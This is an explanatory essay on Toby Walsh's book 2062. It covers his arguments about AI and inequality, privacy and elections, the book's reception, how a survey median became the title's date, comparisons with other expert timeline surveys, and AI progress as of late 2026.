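Walsh's fear about equality is mainly about ownership. In his 2019 interview with DW, he described the risk of an underclass that is "unemployed and unemployable" while a few robot owners hold the wealth. His account of shared code gives a reason to expect this. If one computer learns a skill, the company that owns the program can sell copies to everybody, and a rival with a slightly worse program may sell almost none.

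Inequality can grow this way even if nobody loses a job. As an invented example, suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Automation raises output to 120 but lowers workers' wages to 54, leaving owners with 66. If the government then taxed the owners 12 and gave the money to the workers, workers would have 66 and owners 54, and both would be better off than at the start.

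A universal basic income, one of the remedies the book discusses, works roughly like this transfer, except that everyone receives it. At the 2018 Senate hearing, Ben Spies-Butcher of Macquarie University said that, according to his initial modelling, a basic income for all working-age Australians would cost less than the country's tax concessions for housing and pensions. The payment would have been higher than unemployment benefit at the time. But a basic income would not change who owns the robots, and recipients would depend on future governments to keep paying it.

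The book also covers other remedies, such as breaking up technology monopolies and giving workers representation, and Walsh told the senators that Australia should encourage cooperatives. He also thinks governments should regulate technology companies as they did oil, drug and tobacco companies. Without such measures, he expected technology to increase inequality and cause unrest.

Walsh doesn't expect society to adapt by itself. In *The AI Revolution*, a 2017 essay for the New South Wales education department, he points out that many people became poorer for about half a century at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Inequality later fell, but it took two world wars and a depression to bring about many of the changes that helped, such as the welfare state and stronger labour laws.

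US courts have so far been reluctant to break up technology companies. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had already ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Two months later, Judge James Boasberg rejected the government's case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. No large country has introduced a full basic income.

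Walsh says in the podcast that a small business can now use an AI agent for marketing or personnel work instead of hiring someone, which makes it easier to compete with established firms. But most of those businesses will rent their agents from a few large AI developers, so ownership of AI could remain concentrated even if competition among the businesses using it increases.

### Privacy and elections

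Walsh thinks people have already given away much of their digital privacy through their emails, searches and posts. He forecasts that they will next lose their "analog privacy", the privacy of physical life that used to leave no digital trace. A watch, for example, can record a person's heartbeat, which is much harder to fake than a post. He told UNSW that front doors, fridges and televisions would all respond to voice commands. To do that, they would have to listen for speech.

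AI makes such data far more useful to whoever holds it. Walsh writes in the 2017 essay that East Germany needed neighbours to listen in on neighbours, but now a computer can do the listening. That removes the main practical limit on surveillance, the number of people available to do it. The essay also describes the insurer Admiral's 2016 plan to set prices for young drivers by having software read their Facebook pages. Facebook stopped the plan after a public outcry. Walsh asks whether a company invades our privacy when only an algorithm looks at the data. The Admiral case suggests that it can, since the driver would have paid the higher price whether or not a person had read the posts.

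Walsh wants stronger data laws, and in 2019 he called the EU's General Data Protection Regulation "a beginning". The regulation requires companies to process personal data transparently and gives people a right not to be subject to some decisions that a machine makes alone. In June 2025, Australians gained a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. But that November, the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the EU regulation, partly to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data.

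Walsh's technical remedy is an AI assistant that works for its user and controls what companies and governments learn about them. The assistant would have to know a great deal about its user and keep that information from everyone else, including the company that made it. Today's assistants meet only the first condition. In the podcast, Walsh describes agents that learn all our preferences and manage our diaries and money, and he warns that employees type confidential data into AI tools with no idea where it will end up. He advises businesses to sign contracts that restrict what the provider does with this data, but individuals rarely have the power to negotiate one. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise adverts in most countries.

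Walsh warned that fake video would make it harder to know what a candidate had really said, and that algorithms would let campaigns tailor adverts to small groups of voters. His example in 2017 was Cambridge Analytica, a company that used data from millions of Facebook users to look for swing voters. He was right about the technology, since anyone can now make a convincing fake video by typing a description of it. Establishing how many votes such videos or adverts change is much harder, because researchers would have to know how the same people would have voted without them.

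## How the book was received and what became of its date

Early reviewers couldn't check Walsh's forecasts, so they judged the book mostly on its tone and its remedies. The best-known people associated with the book endorsed it for the publisher. The German edition opens with six endorsements, including one from Brian Christian, a writer on computers and human life, who liked Walsh's argument that a golden age of philosophy is only beginning. In his endorsement, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose later payroll study supported Walsh's worry about young workers, wrote of machines surpassing people in all forms of intelligence. Publishers ask for such praise and print only what helps sell the book, so it is poor evidence of what independent readers thought.

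### Two reviews and a German subtitle

Mal Warwick on Books gave *2062* four stars out of five and called it "refreshingly well balanced". Warwick liked that Walsh took present dangers seriously while dismissing the idea that robots would exterminate us. But Warwick also made Walsh's claims sound firmer than they were. He wrote that Walsh had polled 500 AI professionals, when the number of experts was 301, and he put the heading "There will be no technological singularity" over arguments that one isn't inevitable.

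Joseph Jude, in *Toby Wals’ 2062*, a review for the Indian newspaper The Tribune, also found Walsh's picture of the future realistic, and neither utopian nor dystopian. But he thought the book was weak on solutions because Walsh relied too heavily on government regulation. He argued that UN rules hadn't stopped states from using chemical weapons on their own citizens, and that determined groups could get hold of autonomous weapons too. Jude wanted academics, activists and task forces involved as well. He wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI, such as lending and policing, but not the collection and processing of data.

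The chemical weapons example shows that some governments break bans, but it doesn't show that bans achieve nothing. Jude's point about uses has held up better, since the EU's AI Act of 2024 puts some of its strictest duties on uses such as credit scoring and policing, although it exempts military systems. But regulating only uses would do little to protect the privacy Walsh worried about, because a company or secret police force that already holds the data can find a new use for it later.

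The German publisher, riva, released its edition in 2019, and an Indian edition followed in 2020. The English subtitle, *The World that AI Made*, gives no date for AI matching humans, but the German one translates as "the year in which artificial intelligence will be our equal", which presents an even chance as a certainty.

### How the survey turned into a prediction

UNSW and the press had already presented 2062 as Walsh's own prediction, although it was the midpoint of 301 widely scattered answers from experts. When Walsh spoke at Sydney's Festival of Dangerous Ideas in November 2018, UNSW announced that he had "put a date on this looming reality", and mentioned adaptability, creativity and emotional intelligence, none of which he had asked the experts about. The Indian news agency IANS picked up the announcement, and Business Standard published its story as *AI will match human intelligence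 by 2062*. In August 2019, The Week reported in *Bollywood will start using digital actors predicts AI researcher* that Walsh "has pegged 2062".

Coverage of the survey paper was more careful. CIO's *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion* correctly gave the sample sizes and the medians for a 90% chance. But its reporter went too far in writing that people's predictions depend on how much they know about AI, because Walsh never measured what anybody knew. AI Impacts notes that he seems to have collected no data on the readers' expertise.

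AI Impacts also includes the survey in its collection of AI forecasts. The entry doesn't mention 2062 and lists the results for AI experts, robotics experts and readers separately, which is the most useful form for comparing them with other surveys.

### Other surveys and the effect of wording

The closest comparison is a survey from the year before, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They defined HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061.

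Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The table compares their results with Walsh's and those of a 2026 panel. Only some people in each round received the HLMI question, so the numbers in brackets show how many respondents each HLMI figure is based on. These counts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

| Survey | Respondents | What the machine must be able to do | Even-odds year | Even-odds year for full automation of labour |
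|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 (259) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 301 experts | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) | – |
| Grace's second round, 2022 | 738 (461) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2060 | 2164 |
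| Grace's third round, 2023 | 2,778 (1,714) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 264, including superforecasters | Every non-physical occupation, better than about nine in ten professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | – |

A stricter definition should produce a later date, as Grace and colleagues noted when they compared their wording with Müller and Bostrom's. Yet Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 for a machine that would be much easier to build. They may have been more cautious, or perhaps respondents to both surveys answered from a general feeling about "human-level AI" and paid little attention to the definition.

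The last column suggests that wording matters a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better than a human and at lower cost. Because occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents in 2016 put it 77 years later, and those in 2023 put it 69 years later. Perhaps "tasks" made them think of the tests on which AI was improving, while "occupations" made them think of surgeons and teachers.

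Walsh asked about professions, but only "most" of them, so his experts could leave out the jobs that seemed hardest to automate. That may be why their date is close to Grace's year for HLMI and far from 2138. The shared name makes these differences easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap but attributes to Grace's group the definition used by Walsh and by Müller and Bostrom.

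The form of the question also affects the date. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give equivalent answers to both. In their regression, asking for a year shortened the predicted wait by about 29% (a coefficient of −0.341 on the logarithm of the wait). Walsh asked only for years. If the same effect applied to his experts, asking for probabilities would have lengthened their predicted wait from 45 years to about 63, moving the date from 2062 to about 2080. The estimate is imprecise and barely passes the usual test of statistical significance, but the possible shift of 18 years is far larger than the four-year difference between Walsh's two groups of experts.

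Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In Grace's 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Walsh published no such breakdown for his experts, so nobody can tell how much the 2062 date reflects the mix of countries in his sample.

Between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey, the even-odds year moved only from 2061 to 2060, despite steady progress in AI. It then dropped by 13 years in the next round, which followed the release of ChatGPT. Grace's group had also widened its sample, but the timing suggests that many researchers revised their views after seeing a product that could hold a conversation. According to *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median forecast for the first general AI system on the prediction site Metaculus moved further,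 from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

The most recent expert panel gave a forecast close to Walsh's title year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, which asked panelists whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

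The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of

0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%,

which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. That puts the overall even-odds year at about 2057 or 2058. The calculation is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions. The panel's machine must also be far better at office work than Walsh's, though it never has to lift anything.

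### What Walsh has said about the date since

Walsh has published four more popular books about AI since *2062*, and he has become vaguer about when machines will match humans. *A worse world* (2025), Australian Book Review's review of his *The Shortest History of AI*, describes him as certain that scientists will eventually match human intelligence "in all its richness", but it doesn't mention a year.

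In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, an article for China Daily, Walsh (2025) wrote that it was reasonable to expect AI to outsmart humans "in the lifetime of our children", and that AGI "might even happen in our own lifetime". The first estimate is compatible with 2062, but the second suggests an earlier date, because Walsh was 55 in August 2019 and would be about 98 in 2062.

He said in the same article that what surprised him most about AI was the speed and scale of change, and that many people's timelines were "rapidly shrinking". Walsh listed several forecasts without choosing between them. Elon Musk said 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said 2026 or 2027, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said 2029. Yann LeCun was more cautious, expecting several more decades, as was Gary Marcus, who said 10 or 100 years.

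His latest book, *God AI*, came out in September 2026. In his review for The Point, *Build God then we'll talk* (2026), Bill Browne says that Walsh gives several reasons why general intelligence and superintelligence might be out of reach, but expects smarter-than-human AI "probably within this lifetime". That is Browne's paraphrase, but it is stronger than the "might" of 2025. Walsh has therefore moved the date forward in these statements without naming a new one.

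Walsh's view of the danger has changed more. In *2062* he put the odds of robots wiping out humanity at virtually nil, but *God AI*, as Browne describes it, explains why people are right to worry about extinction. He has also become more tentative about what will succeed us. In the first chapter of *2062* he states that *Homo digitalis* will replace us, but in UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity* he calls AI "perhaps the next step in our evolution".

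In August 2026 Walsh attended the AI conference whose 2011 authors he had surveyed, and gave an interview that appeared in the Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh* (2026). He said he uses AI to go through scientific literature and to help with proofs, but still writes his own speeches because "writing is thinking". He also said that academics who don't use AI won't be able to compete.

### How close the machines are in December 2026

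METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model completes it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the time horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a grader can check.

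Experts have struggled to keep up with this progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2028. The best model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from that, or about five months at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. The 2030 forecast now looks much too late, although METR's rate is for tasks that models complete half the time, and reliability may improve more slowly.

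As another example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

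People who expect HLMI soon have done better on some short-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030, many of them junior AI professionals worried about its dangers. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly right. This accuracy doesn't show they are right about 2030, since a trend can continue for a year and still stop before it reaches HLMI.

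The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its early dates, goes further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). It says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and it gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. That is a reason to expect fast progress in software, but much weaker evidence about how soon machines will do physical work such as rewiring a house.

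Walsh's definition requires machines to do both kinds of work. They look close to matching people at programming, translation and routine legal drafting, and a model already does parts of those jobs better than a typical professional. A whole profession is harder to match because it includes noticing what a client forgot to mention and taking responsibility over months. Many jobs that look like desk work also have a physical side, such as a doctor examining patients or a teacher keeping order in a classroom.

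Physical trades are the furthest from automation. A plumber works in a different house every day, often in a cramped space with old, badly fitted pipes. The outcomes of two 2016 forecasts already suggest that physical work is taking longer to automate. Grace's respondents expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Language models were writing good school essays by 2023. Driverless trucks run on some American roads, but they can't yet drive everywhere a typical driver does.

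The ambiguity of "most" therefore matters more than it did in 2017. Suppose that 60 of 100 professions need only a computer, but that 55% of all workers are in the other 40, which would require robots. A machine that mastered all the computer work could do most professions, but not the work of most people. Forecasters could then disagree about whether HLMI had arrived, depending on whether they counted professions or workers.

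Employment figures won't settle the argument either, because the definition concerns what a computer "might be able to" do. HLMI could exist for years while employers, regulators and customers still preferred people.

### What an early arrival would show

The experts' median year for a 10% chance of HLMI was about 2035, and the readers' was 2026. The year 2026 is ending without HLMI, since machines still can't do most physical jobs. This is only weak evidence against the readers' forecast, which implied a 90% chance that HLMI would not exist by now.

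An arrival in the next few years would count against the experts. Suppose HLMI appears between 2027 and 2030, and treat each group's medians as if they were a single person's forecast. The experts spread 10% over the 18 years from 2017 to 2035, or about 0.56 percentage points a year if the spread is even, which makes about 2.2% for those four years. The readers went from 10% in 2026 to 50% in 2039, about 3.1 points a year, or 12.3% for the same period. Since

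12.3 / 2.2 ≈ 5.6,

an arrival by 2030 would be more than five times as likely on the readers' forecast as on the experts'.

That is substantial evidence, but it comes from one event. The 301 experts were all forecasting the same thing, so they would mostly be wrong together. A single surprise can't show whether AI researchers are bad forecasters in general, or that the readers understood the technology better. The readers may have picked early dates because they had just read in Walsh's article about machines beating people at one game after another.

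It would, however, undermine the advice Walsh drew from the survey in 2018, that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared. He based that advice on the later dates that experts gave, and the book's title draws attention to the year they gave for a 50% chance. A government deciding when to start preparing has more use for the year they gave for a 10% chance, about 2035, because people routinely insure against much less likely events.
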